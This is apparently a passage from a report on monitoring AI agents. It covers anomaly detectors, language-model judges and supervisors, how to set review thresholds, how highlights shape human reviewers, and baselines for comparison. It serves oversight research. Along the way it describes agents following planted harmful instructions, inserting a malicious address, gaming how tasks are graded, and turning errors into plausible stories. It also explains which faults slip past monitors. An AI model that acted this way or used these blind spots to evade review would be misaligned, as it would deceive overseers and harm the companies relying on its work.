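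For the purchasing agent, the same version caught 93% of the abnormal runs, and 93% of its flags were real. The reported accuracy implies that about half of the test runs were abnormal and that the detector flagged about 7% of the normal ones. If only 1% of runs were abnormal, as at the invoice company, the same detector would produce about 79 flags a week, of which only 9 would be real.

Advani (2026) trained Trajectory Guard, a neural network that compares an agent's actions with its task, on 5,752 good runs. The network turns the task description into one list of numbers and the sequence of actions into another. Training moves the two lists closer when they belong to the same run and farther apart when they don't. The network also learns to rebuild the sequence of actions from its compressed form. A run looks suspicious if its actions fit the task poorly or the network cannot rebuild them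 well.

On a test with similar numbers of good and bad runs, Trajectory Guard caught 91% of the bad runs, and 94% of the runs it flagged were bad. Most of the difficulty in that test came from invalid steps inserted by another AI model, so real faults may be harder to spot. The detector also did worse on runs of more than ten steps. Advani found that averaging all the steps of a run before looking for outliers worked poorly, because the many normal steps hid the abnormal one.

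Naagarajan and Streif avoid this by scoring each run by its strangest step. Their detector reads the agent's activations, the numbers inside its AI model, just before each step. If $h_t$ is the list of activations at step $t$, the score of the step is

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert\frac{h_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right\rVert_2,$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each activation over successful runs and d is how many activations there are. The run's score is the highest z in it. This scored 0.79 on the accuracy measure, against 0.55 for a method that compared the text of runs. A company that rents its model from another firm usually can't see the activations, though.

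Rules for flagging anomalies need no training. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) monitors an agent's system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file or contact another computer. This exposes actions that a trace leaves out. If the agent runs a script that uploads passwords, the trace may show one successful command, while the system calls show the script opening the password file and contacting an outside address.

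Bühler and colleagues distinguish prohibitions, such as never reading a private key, from obligations, such as following a developer's instructions. One system call is enough to prove that an agent broke a prohibition, but software can't detect a failed obligation until the run ends. In the invoice case, a rule can immediately stop a payment to an unlisted account. A rule requiring the agent to check that the goods arrived needs a deadline, which should be just before payment.

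In their security test, agents carried out planted harmful instructions in 18 runs, and the prohibitions caught 14 of them. The prohibitions raised no alarm in the other 32 runs, but that is too few runs to establish a very low false alarm rate. The true rate could still be as high as about 9%, using the rule that an event not seen in n independent trials could have a rate of up to about 3/n. In all four missed runs, the agent had added a malicious address to the settings of a code project. It had permission to change those settings, and the address would do harm only if the agent later sent code to it.

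### Language models as judges and supervisors

A language model can read a whole trace and judge whether something went wrong, including faults that nobody thought to write a rule for. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on 1,505 pairs of AI responses to the same request, only one of which contained misbehavior. The misbehavior included writing insecure code, giving in to a misleading hint, and gaming the way a task was graded. Each of 22 models judged all 3,010 responses.

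The models missed from under 10% to about 70% of the misbehavior. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. This compares different models, so it doesn't show what happens when a company makes one model stricter. The correlation is also moderate, and many models did worse than others on both measures, so choosing a better judge can reduce both misses and false alarms.

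When asked to quote evidence for their verdicts, the judges missed fewer open violations of safety rules or permissions, but their false alarms rose sharply. Yang and colleagues suggest that the request encourages judges to read too much into suspicious-looking text. Asking for quotes did little to help the judges catch responses swayed by a misleading hint, which they often missed. The fault in these responses may be spread through the reasoning, with no single sentence to quote.

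Training helped mainly with familiar faults. After training on insecure code, a small model went from missing 59% of such faults to missing none, but it missed 86% of the code that gamed its tests. A company that trains a judge on last year's invoice fraud should expect it to miss new kinds of fraud more often.

A model that recognizes a failing run still has to decide when to step in. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this with agents doing office work for a simulated online retailer, such as refunding late deliveries. An AI supervisor followed each run and saw every irreversible action before the agent carried it out. It could allow the action or, once per run, replace it with another. The agent then continued on its own.

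To measure an intervention's effect, the researchers restored the simulation to the moment before it and let the agent continue five times with the new action and five times with its original one. The supervisor's score was the difference in success rates, so the supervisor got no credit for runs in which the agent would have recovered anyway.

Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. All five supervisors stepped in on nearly every failing run, but the success rate rose by 46 percentage points with the best supervisor and 31 with the worst. The worst, GPT-6.1 Sol, was among the best at diagnosing the same failures afterwards, when its corrections raised success by 45 points. During live runs, it tended to step in early and make the agent read another document or order, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake. The other three models that took both tests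 showed no significant difference between them. Still, a company choosing a live supervisor should test it on live decisions rather than on how well it explains past failures.

The supervisors stepped in on 1 to 8 of the 25 runs heading for success. These mistakes did little damage in the simulation, but the same rates would produce 40 to 317 false alarms a week among the invoice company's 990 good runs. These estimates are very rough because they are based on only 25 good runs.

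### How many flags are real

All of these detectors face the same arithmetic. Let H and F now stand for the shares of faulty and good runs that a detector flags, and b for the base rate. The share of flags that are real, known as precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{bH}{bH+(1-b)F}.$$

Suppose a detector catches 90% of faulty runs and flags 5% of good ones, roughly what Trajectory Guard achieved in its test. It flags 9 of the company's 10 faulty runs and about 50 of the 990 good ones. The reviewer gets about 59 flags, and 15% of them are real. If the detector flagged only 0.5% of good runs and still caught 90% of the faulty ones, the reviewer would get about 14 flags, and 65% of them would be real.

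Such an improvement requires a better detector. If the company only raises the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a run, the detector will also miss more real faults. If the scores of good and faulty runs follow bell curves of equal width, cutting false flags to 0.5% would reduce the catch rate from 90% to 64%. The loss can be much larger. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector for calls in which an agent leaks information. At one threshold, it caught 82% of the leaks and flagged 5.5% of the calls in runs where the agent refused to leak anything, and 24% of its flags were correct. At a stricter threshold, it flagged only 0.1% of those calls but caught just 21% of the leaks.

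The detector that reads activations has a similar problem. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that if it flags 10% of good runs, 25% of the runs it flags are actual failures when one run in 20 fails, but only 6% are when one in 100 fails. They recommend using it to rank runs for review, not to replace the reviewer.

False alarms also add up within a run. If a detector checks each of 12 steps separately and flags 5% of good steps at random, 46% of good runs will have at least one flag. In practice, flags tend to cluster in the same runs, which lowers that share somewhat. False alarms also add up when several detectors run side by side. Srivastava and Paul found that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of clean sessions, together flagged 47%. A company should therefore set its limit on the combined score for the whole run, since that determines how much the reviewer has to read.

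### Setting the threshold

Reviewer time is one limit on how many runs can be flagged. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) treat that time as fixed and look for the detector and threshold that catch the most harm while flagging no more than 10% of harmless runs. For the invoice company, 10% would mean 99 false flags a week, but its reviewer can read only 60 runs, so the company needs a limit of about 5%.

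The cost of a miss gives another. Reading a flagged run is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents is greater than the cost of reading it. If a reading costs C and a missed fault costs L, the company should flag every run whose probability of being faulty is above

$$p^* = \frac{C}{L}.$$

This assumes that the reviewer always recognizes the fault and can still prevent the loss. If that happens only half the time, p* doubles.

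Suppose a 15-minute reading costs $10. The table shows the same detector at four thresholds, again assuming bell curves. The last column gives the cost of a missed fault at which each threshold is best.

| Good runs flagged | Faults caught (of 10) | Flags per week | Flags that are real | Best if a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 9.6 | 119 | 8% | $2,000 |
| 5% | 9.0 | 59 | 15% | $590 |
| 2.1% | 8.2 | 29 | 28% | $200 |
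| 0.5% | 6.4 | 11 | 56% | $48 |

If a missed fault costs $200, the reviewer should get 29 flags and will have time for another 31 runs. If it costs $2,000, the best threshold produces about twice as many flags as the reviewer can handle. The company could give the reviewer only the 60 most suspicious runs, or also pay someone about $600 a week to read the other flagged runs. The extra reading would catch a little over half a fault a week on average, worth about $1,100.

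Whether to move the threshold depends on the runs close to it, so a company that looks only at average precision can easily set it too low. At the 5% setting, 15% of flagged runs are faulty, but the least suspicious of them has only about a 1.7% chance of being faulty.

Human review sometimes costs more than it saves. In the payment system that Srivastava and Paul studied, the median payment was $0.007, and one review cost 143 times as much. Reviewing single payments of that size isn't worth the cost, but a person could review an agent's total spending or a repeated pattern.

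Companies often have few known faults to estimate the catch rate from, but they can set the false alarm rate using only good runs. They score a set of runs known to be good and place the threshold so that, say, 5% of them score above it. A lower false alarm rate requires more runs. With the 64 successful runs that Naagarajan and Streif had, each run is 1.6% of the total, so a company could not reliably set a rate of 0.5%.

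Coarse scores also make it hard to set a precise threshold. Srivastava and Paul wanted to automatically block at most 1% of clean sessions, but in two of three repetitions they blocked between 1.5% and 1.9%. Many clean sessions shared the highest possible score, so any stricter threshold would have blocked nothing. A language model that rates runs from 1 to 10 can have the same problem. Pramod and colleagues average several ratings of the same action, which gives a finer scale.

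### Faults that never look unusual

Problems are most likely to look unusual when they involve loops, tool errors or actions outside the agent's normal limits. They are less likely to look unusual when the agent fails to do something. For example, an agent that fails to pay an invoice may leave a short, tidy trace that ends with a polite message. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs and found that the agent took a step that put the goal out of reach in only 11% of them. In the rest, it stopped too soon. When they kept only failures without any tool error, the accuracy of their best detector fell to 0.62, not far above guessing.

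Pathak and colleagues' detectors similarly missed failures in which the agent took a wrong but short path, without loops or errors, so all the counts stayed in the normal range. Overcharging within the range of ordinary price changes and the malicious address in the project settings also escaped detection because neither exceeded a limit.

A detector can also miss a fault because the fault is so common. If the agent has applied the wrong tax rate to every invoice since it was installed, a detector trained on the agent's past runs will not flag the wrong rate and may flag the first invoice with the right one.

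People sometimes notice failures that automated checks miss. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. People looking at the system's output caught about 70% of the silent failures, while the automated checks reported no problem during most incidents. In the cases Wu considers most dangerous, the language model had turned an error into a fluent, plausible account for the user. The 70% figure comes from a single system and covers only failures that somebody eventually found.

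### Reading runs that nobody flagged

A company that reads only flagged runs will never learn how many faults its detector misses. To estimate that number, it can also read a random sample of the unflagged runs. In the case where a miss costs $200, the reviewer has 31 readings left for the 971 unflagged runs, which contain about two faults if the detector works as expected. The sample will include a fault about once every 17 weeks, so it adds very little to the number of faults caught.

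Reading a sample of unflagged runs is more useful as a check on the detector, but it is slow. If the reviewer finds no faults in ten weeks, or 310 readings, the true rate could still be almost 1% by the 3/n rule. That is about nine missed faults a week, which could be more than half of all faults. After a full year with no faults found, the upper limit would fall to about two a week.

However, a single find can be worth far more than one payment if it reveals a recurring fault. Once the reviewer discovers that a supplier has been overcharging, the company can check all of that supplier's invoices and write a rule for future ones. Random checks can also expose mistakes in the records of which runs were good. In *The Art of Building Verifiers*, an expert rechecked 30 randomly chosen runs that annotators had labeled successful and judged that 8 had failed.

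The company can get more from the same 31 readings by sampling large payments more often than small ones. It should record each payment's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly, or the estimate of missed faults will be wrong. The reviewer should also read these runs without knowing whether the detector flagged them, to guard against automation bias.

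## How highlighting changes what reviewers catch and miss

When a detector flags a run, the reviewer still has to find the fault, which may be a single line in a long trace, such as an altered account number. A highlight marks that line, for example with a yellow background, and leaves the rest of the trace unchanged.

Review software often combines highlights with other aids. It can move a run to the top of the queue, which changes when someone reads the run but not how it looks once open. It can hide steps that seem harmless, so reviewers will miss any fault there unless they unfold them. It can also add an explanation, for example that the account number differs from the one on the supplier's last 14 invoices, or give a verdict, such as "probably fraud". A highlight on its own only marks a place, although most reviewers will guess that the software found something suspicious there.

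### How a mark affects a search

Reviewers miss some faults because they never look at them, and others because they look and see nothing wrong. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* describes both problems in breast screening, where readers overlook some cancers and notice but dismiss others. Highlights should help most with faults that nobody looks at, because a conspicuous mark attracts the eye almost automatically. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) suggests that this happens even when experimenters tell people to ignore the marks.

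A mark also changes how likely a fault seems. If the software marks altered account numbers as accurately as the detector in the earlier example flagged faulty runs, a marked line has a 15% chance of being wrong and an unmarked one about 0.1%. A reviewer who knows this should refuse a marked line on less evidence than an unmarked one, so it's reasonable to pay somewhat less attention to unmarked lines. This becomes a mistake when reviewers overestimate the detector or relax about faults it never looks for, for example by taking an unmarked price as a sign that the price is right when the software doesn't check prices.

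Highlights can also lead reviewers to stop searching early. A reviewer who finds one highlight, on an odd invoice date, and confirms the date is harmless may feel the job is done. People already quit sooner when faults are rare, and the last highlight gives them an obvious place to stop.

Whether marks reduce misses overall therefore depends on how many faults they cover. Let g be the rise in the catch rate for marked faults and l the fall for unmarked ones, both compared with reviewing without any marks. Marks reduce the total number of misses if the share of faults they cover is above

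$$q^* = \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

A reviewer might catch 70% of faults without marks, but 90% of marked faults and only 50% of unmarked ones when marks are present. The gain (g) and the loss (l) are both 20 points, so this reviewer catches more faults overall only if the marks cover more than half of all faults. A more careful reviewer might catch 85% without marks, 90% of marked faults and 65% of unmarked ones. Here the gain is 5 points and the loss is 20, so the marks must cover more than 80% of faults. An experiment needs some reviewing without marks to measure both g and l, and several experiments don't include any.

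### Computer-aided detection in mammography

For decades, radiologists have used computer-aided detection, software that highlights areas of a medical image that may show disease. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) cites an estimate that using this software in mammography costs over $400 million a year.

In a large study by Lehman and colleagues, which Patterson and Kunar summarize, radiologists at many screening centers performed no better with the marks than without them. Researchers had typically tested the software on image sets with far more cancers than radiologists see in real screening.

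Laboratory experiments suggest one reason. Kunar describes earlier work with colleagues in which people without medical experience looked for rare masses in mammograms after training. They missed fewer masses when software had marked the masses correctly than when they worked without marks. But when the software marked the wrong place or nothing at all, they missed many more, an effect psychologists call over-reliance.

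Eye-tracking studies have had similar results. Drew and colleagues had people search for a letter T among L's and found that misleading marks did more harm when T's were rare. Du-Crow and colleagues found that people who knew marks would appear after a first look covered less of the image during that look than people who expected no marks.

United States regulators require radiologists to read a mammogram unaided before they turn on the software's marks. Kunar tested whether this order helps. Twenty people without medical training judged 1,000 mammograms in each of two sessions, and 100 of the 1,000 contained a mass. Simulated software marked 60 of the masses correctly, marked the wrong place in 20 cases and left 20 unmarked. It also marked a quarter of the healthy images. In one session the marks appeared with the image, while in the other people answered first, then saw any marks and answered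 again.

People missed 29% of the masses when the marks appeared immediately and 21% when they appeared later, with no significant difference in false alarms. The improvement came from images where the mark was in the wrong place. When the mark was correct, people missed more masses if it appeared later (11%) than if it appeared immediately (6%).

This is weaker evidence for late marks than it seems. Participants reported whether an image contained a cancer but not where, so anyone who said yes because of a misplaced mark got credit for finding the mass. They spent about half a second on the second look, compared with 1.3 seconds on the first, so they probably did not search again. Their overall sensitivity (d′) was the same in both sessions. The best order also depends on the detector. If its marks are nearly always right, showing them from the start might help more.

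People usually don't ask for marks when they are optional. In another experiment, Kunar let participants decide after each answer whether to see the marks, and they chose to see them for 34% of the images. They missed 32% of the masses, compared with 26% when marks appeared automatically, but their false alarm rate was 17% instead of 30%.

### What reviewers infer from the lack of a mark

Patterson and Kunar replaced the marks with a short message beside the image. Their 152 participants each judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. A message warning of cancer appeared beside 20 of these 30 images and, wrongly, beside 90 of the 270 healthy ones. About half of the participants saw no message beside the other images, while the rest saw "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

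People missed more cancers when every image had a message than when only warnings were shown. The gap in miss rates between cancers with and without a warning was also wider, while false alarms did not differ. An explicit all-clear therefore seems to do more harm than leaving the image unmarked. Every group saw some messages, so the experiments don't show whether either version is better than no messages at all.

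The wording of the warning also affected how many cancers participants missed, but the results are hard to interpret. Participants missed the fewest when the warning read "Cancer Present" and the other images had no message. When it read "Cancer Likely" and the other images had no message, they missed more of the cancers that had a warning than of those that didn't, a result Patterson and Kunar could not explain.

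Warning people that the software makes mistakes can help if the warning is strong enough. In the first experiment of *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023), telling participants beforehand about the benefits or the costs of the marks made no difference. In two further experiments, a stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced over-reliance. Telling people how accurate the marks are may not work as well, since *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* found that it made decisions worse.

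In all these experiments, people without medical training looked for masses that the researchers had pasted into healthy images, and no patient was at risk. Laboratory studies overstated how much vigilance declines in real screening, and they may also overstate over-reliance. But in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong AI ratings also misled experienced radiologists, so expertise alone probably doesn't remove the problem.

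### The Swedish screening trial

Detection software has improved since the early systems. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 105,915 women in Sweden. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group, as is standard in Sweden, and the other group received AI-supported screening.

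Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Readers correctly passed 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so the higher detection rate did not come simply from recalling more women. In interim results, AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial.

The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. They occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). This 12% difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, which was the trial's main question.

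Interval cancers are the more direct evidence of misses. If sensitivity is the share of all screening and interval cancers that screening found, the figures imply that it found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Most of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening, so the rise in sensitivity overstates the fall in interval cancers. Finding the additional cancers earlier may still have helped the women.

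The marks were also only part of the change. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* explains that the AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. The improvement may have come from this sorting, from the marks, or from readers looking harder at cases they knew the AI had rated as risky. The result is therefore good evidence for the whole system but weaker evidence for the marks alone. To isolate the effect of the marks, a trial would have to sort cases the same way in both groups and show the marks to only one.

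### Marks on AI-written code

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing what to highlight. Thirty programmers each had three short AI-written programs to correct, with 10 minutes per program. One program had no highlights. Another had highlights on the tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) to which the AI model had assigned the lowest probability when it wrote them. The third had highlights on the tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed when correcting the same program. Across the three programs, both methods highlighted about the same amount of text.

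Low probability is a poor indicator of errors. A model may give a variable name a low probability only because many other names would have worked as well, and it may give a high probability to a line that is wrong. In the experiment, the low-probability highlights often fell on correct code. One participant saw so many of them that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

Programmers finished faster with marks based on earlier edits (8.6 minutes on average) than with marks based on probability (9.6 minutes). Without marks they took 9.3 minutes, which was not significantly different from either time. Their code passed 50% of the tests with edit-based marks, 38% without marks and 30% with probability-based marks, but these differences could be due to chance. Many programmers ran out of time, which makes both measures harder to interpret.

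Programmers changed or removed 65% of the tokens covered by edit-based marks, but only 47% of the same tokens when they were unmarked. Probability-based marks raised the share only from 23% to 26%. Programmers mostly left marked code alone if they saw nothing wrong with it.

The experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues offers no sign that marks reduced the attention people paid to unmarked code. With edit-based marks, people left 87% of unmarked tokens unchanged, compared with 79% of all tokens in programs without marks. But the 79% includes the faulty tokens that the marks would have covered. Excluding those tokens, using the reported averages, raises the 79% to about 87%.

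Results from one of the programs suggest that highlighting may have led some people to stop checking early. The program needed one small correction to pass the tests, and the edit-based highlight marked exactly the character that needed changing. But the corrected program still failed in a rare case that the tests did not cover. Three of the nine people with this highlight missed the remaining error, about the same share as in the other groups. Those three submitted after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes for people who missed it without highlights. The groups are too small to support a stronger conclusion.

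These marks were also unusually good, because six people had already corrected the same programs. A company would have to use corrections to earlier runs to predict which parts of a new run need correcting.

### Marks on doubtful claims

Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, tested marks on AI answers about a fictional company's documents. Twelve people each read 80 answers, 20 with each of four displays, and took a short quiz on each. They could open the source documents to check a claim. Some answers contained a statement that the documents contradicted or did not support.

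| Display | Quiz answers correct | Times people opened the documents, per 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 78% | – |
| One color for all doubtful sentences | 84% | – |
| Separate colors for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 88% | 12.3 |
| Separate colors and a written explanation | 87% | 9.1 |

All three kinds of marks improved accuracy over no marks. The differences among the three could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that explanations are useless. People ranked the display with explanations as the most useful, although it brought no measurable gain over the other two. Some said the explanations saved them effort or let them answer immediately, which may be why they opened the documents less often. A company that chooses a review screen by asking reviewers which they prefer could easily pick one that discourages checking.

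The detector in this study marked all 104 sentences in which the researchers had planted errors and only 19 of the 501 others. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of marks but gave the researchers almost no chance to see what happens when a detector misses an error.

In a follow-up, Kamei and colleagues reversed the labels on half of the answers. People got 79% of the quiz questions right on those answers and 90% on the rest. People without marks scored 78%, so wrong marks may have canceled the benefit without doing further harm. But the follow-up always came last and used different answers, which could explain part of the difference.

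Detectors miss more in other material. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) is a collection of AI-written texts in which people labeled the unsupported passages. A detector's marks at least partly overlapped 75% of these passages. An AI model examined the rest and attributed 64% of them to labeling mistakes, so the detector may have missed only around a tenth of the real errors. But a mark can overlap a passage without covering the important words.

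Some detectors have a model answer several times and mark the claims that vary. *SpanUQ* (2026) points out that this fails when the model confidently repeats an error, and that readers may wrongly assume someone has checked the unmarked text.

### Critic models and automated code review

A critic model is a language model that reads another model's output and comments on its faults. OpenAI trained an early one, CriticGPT, to review code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared it with paid contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught more of the bugs that other contractors had deliberately inserted.

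The researchers also gave some contractors the critic's comments as a starting point. These contractors wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, but no more thorough than the critic's own, and they reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than the critic. They often deleted the critic's comments but less often added new ones. This filtering makes a review more precise but does little to find what the critic overlooked. An invoice reviewer who receives a list of suspicious lines might also mostly remove items rather than look for missing ones.

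Critics can also expose errors that human reviewers have missed. McAleese and colleagues ran their critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a second contractor read its comments and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem made the answer substantially worse. Second contractors who rechecked flawless-rated answers without a critic gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading the comments, because the critic had also picked out the answers most likely to be faulty.

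By late 2025, OpenAI was using a more capable reviewer throughout its own engineering work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that letting the reviewer search the whole code project and run the code exposed more serious faults and produced fewer false alarms than having it read only the changed lines. The team also accepted somewhat more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers will bypass a tool that wastes their time.

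Their rule for when a comment is worth showing also works for highlights. If S is the loss that a correct mark prevents, V the cost of checking a mark and F the additional damage from a false one, a mark is worthwhile when its chance of being correct is above

$$p = \frac{V+F}{S+F}.$$

Suppose the invoice reviewer takes a minute, or about 67 cents, to check a marked line, and catching a fault saves $200. If false marks do no other damage, a mark is justified when the chance of a fault is at least 0.3%. If each false mark also does $10 of damage because the reviewer takes later marks less seriously, the chance has to be at least about 5%. A company that ignores this damage will mark far too many lines. The $10 is a guess, and a company would have to estimate the real figure from how its reviewers respond as false marks accumulate.

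The reviewer comments on 36% of the code changes that OpenAI's cloud coding agent produces, and 46% of these comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. These rates show that developers take the comments seriously, but they don't measure how many bugs developers would have found without them. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer accepted changes now need repairs, but give no figures or comparison group. They also warn that teams could come to treat a review without comments as "a guarantee of safety", much as people in the laboratory relaxed when told that an image showed no cancer.

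### Evidence or verdicts

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied how much the software should tell reviewers about what it has found. People judged whether sentences from AI answers were accurate, with help from an AI fact-checker. It searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a level of confidence.

The fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average human rating. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, below the 71.3% for a majority vote of the human raters. The researchers therefore gave these sentences to people and tested nine forms of assistance, each with a separate group of roughly 70 raters. The table shows some of the results for individual raters.

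| What raters saw | When the fact-checker was right | When the fact-checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71% correct | 62% correct |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79% correct | 64% correct (not a significant change) |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% correct | Significantly worse |
| Verdict and confidence | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
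| Two opposing arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

Raters who saw the reasoning and the verdict benefited most when the fact-checker was right, but did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Overall, they were not significantly more accurate than unaided raters. Only the selected quotations raised overall accuracy significantly, from 69% to 73%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, describes the same danger, that people given an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to it.

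The fact-checker was 87.7% accurate on its own. Combining its confident verdicts with human ratings of the remaining sentences raised accuracy to 89.3% when the raters worked alone and 91.3% when they saw the quotations. But the researchers collected the ratings with quotations later, after many raters had practiced, which may explain part of the two-point gain.

Practice also changed which help was useful. By the last round, unaided raters had improved from 75% to 83% on the full set. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and raters who saw the complete output with its verdict and confidence did worse than those who worked alone. This matches the coverage arithmetic, in which better reviewers can gain less from help and lose more. A company that tests a display on new staff should test it again once those staff have experience.

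### Marking a trace

The fact-checking results support showing evidence with each highlight but no verdict. For example, the screen could show a highlighted account number next to the number on the supplier's previous invoice and the email requesting the change. The reviewer would still have to decide whether the email is genuine. A "probably fraud" label would save time when it is correct, but it might lead the reviewer to refuse legitimate payments without reading the email. A label such as "account changed" seems a reasonable compromise, since it describes what the software detected without judging it. Separate colors for different problems could serve the same purpose, though people in the study by Kamei and colleagues took about 11% longer with two colors than with one.

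It is harder to decide when to show the marks. Reading a mammogram takes about a minute, so a first look without marks adds little time, but a close reading of a trace takes 15 minutes in the invoice example. The reviewer could look at the request, the invoice and the payment without marks, give a provisional answer, and then see the marks while reading the full trace. This would preserve an independent judgment of the parts that matter most. Reviewers might still skim the first part because they know marks are coming, as Du-Crow and colleagues' participants did. For an approval prompt that someone answers in 20 seconds, two stages would probably be too slow, so the marks should appear from the start.

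For unmarked steps, the screen could list what the software compared, such as the account number, the amount and the purchase order, and state that it did not check the price against the contract. It should not show a green tick or the words "no problems found" on these steps. Reviewers would then know where the absence of a mark is informative. The list is more specific than a general accuracy figure, but it needs testing because advice that sounds helpful has sometimes failed to help.

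### How well the fourth premise holds

The fourth premise was that reviewers look at what is highlighted, judge it on its merits, and go on reading the rest. People do look at marks, and good marks improve their work, at least when the marks cover nearly every fault. They are less reliable at judging marked items on their merits, and false marks increased false alarms in the mammogram experiments. The weakest part of the premise is that they go on reading the rest as before. Laboratory volunteers clearly missed more when a mark was absent or misplaced, although the programmers did not.

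Highlights can be worthwhile even if the premise is only partly true. If the invoice company's marks fall on the right line in 75% of faulty runs, they would help the reviewer who needs 50% coverage and harm the careful one who needs 80%. The 75% is also an average across kinds of fault. Marks might cover nearly all altered account numbers but almost no overcharges within the normal range of prices. For those overcharges, any loss of attention to unmarked lines would have almost no offsetting benefit, and better marks on account numbers could make the loss worse by increasing the reviewer's trust in the software. The company could limit this by showing some runs without marks, starting with the random sample of unflagged runs that it already reads to check the detector.

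## What can serve as a known-good baseline

A reviewer can't learn much from a highlighted account number without seeing the number the company used before. That earlier number comes from a known-good baseline, here a past payment that someone judged correct. Companies and researchers also compare runs with looser references, such as another model's behavior or a written rule. The choice of reference matters because the same difference can suggest fraud in one comparison and mean nothing in another.

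### Five kinds of baseline

The simplest baseline is one approved run of the same task. For an invoice, this might be last month's payment to the same supplier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls such a run a golden trajectory and gives tests that rerun the agent on the same input. They check whether the agent uses the same tools in the same order, gives an answer close in meaning to the approved one, and uses at most 20% more tokens. A difference could be a fault or another correct way to do the job. Even a sound agent rarely repeats a run exactly, because the model's output varies, outside data change, and retries add steps (*Chronicle*, 2026).

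A set of successful runs can serve as a baseline that allows for different ways of solving the same task. *AgentLens* (2026) merges two or more runs that solved the same programming task into a tree. Runs that start the same way share a trunk until they diverge into branches, so each path through the tree is a known solution. If a new run leaves the tree, the agent did something that no run in the set did.

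That is informative only if the set covers most of the correct routes. The Good-Turing estimate puts the chance that the next run takes a new route at roughly the number of routes seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs in the set. If 200 approved invoice runs include 12 routes that occur only once, about 6% of future good runs will take a new route. That makes 59 false flags a week, enough to fill nearly all of the reviewer's time.

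The previous version of the system is a natural baseline after an update. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of test cases that a company reruns whenever the model, the instructions or the reference documents change. The tests check for broken constraints, such as new factual errors or weaker refusals, and don't require the new outputs to match the old ones word for word.

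*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a regression as a drop in success rate larger than a chosen margin. In its example, an agent routes 93% of customer requests correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider has updated the model without telling anyone. A single failed run proves little, so the tests allow a third verdict, "inconclusive", when there are too few runs to decide. Detecting a ten-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario. With 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 per run, one check would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

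The figure of 100 is about right if the company already knows that the old version succeeds 90% of the time. If it has to estimate that rate too, it needs about 210 runs of each version. Small changes in the rate of a rare fault are even harder to detect. Someone would have to judge about 1,200 runs to notice that the share of faulty invoice runs had doubled from 1% to 2%.

Bhardwaj reduces the cost by comparing the agent's behavior, including its tool use and output structure, instead of only whether it succeeds. In the experiments, this detected 86% of changes where pass-or-fail tests detected none. But a change in behavior may be an improvement, so a person still has to review it.

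Another model doing the same task can also serve as a reference, although nobody has judged its runs correct. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) compares each agent's mix of actions with the average across agents, using samples of 100 runs. One agent spent an unusually large share of its actions evaluating its work. It was solving math problems and had instructions to verify its answers, and either could explain the difference. Comparisons between models are therefore much easier to interpret when the models have the same tasks and instructions.

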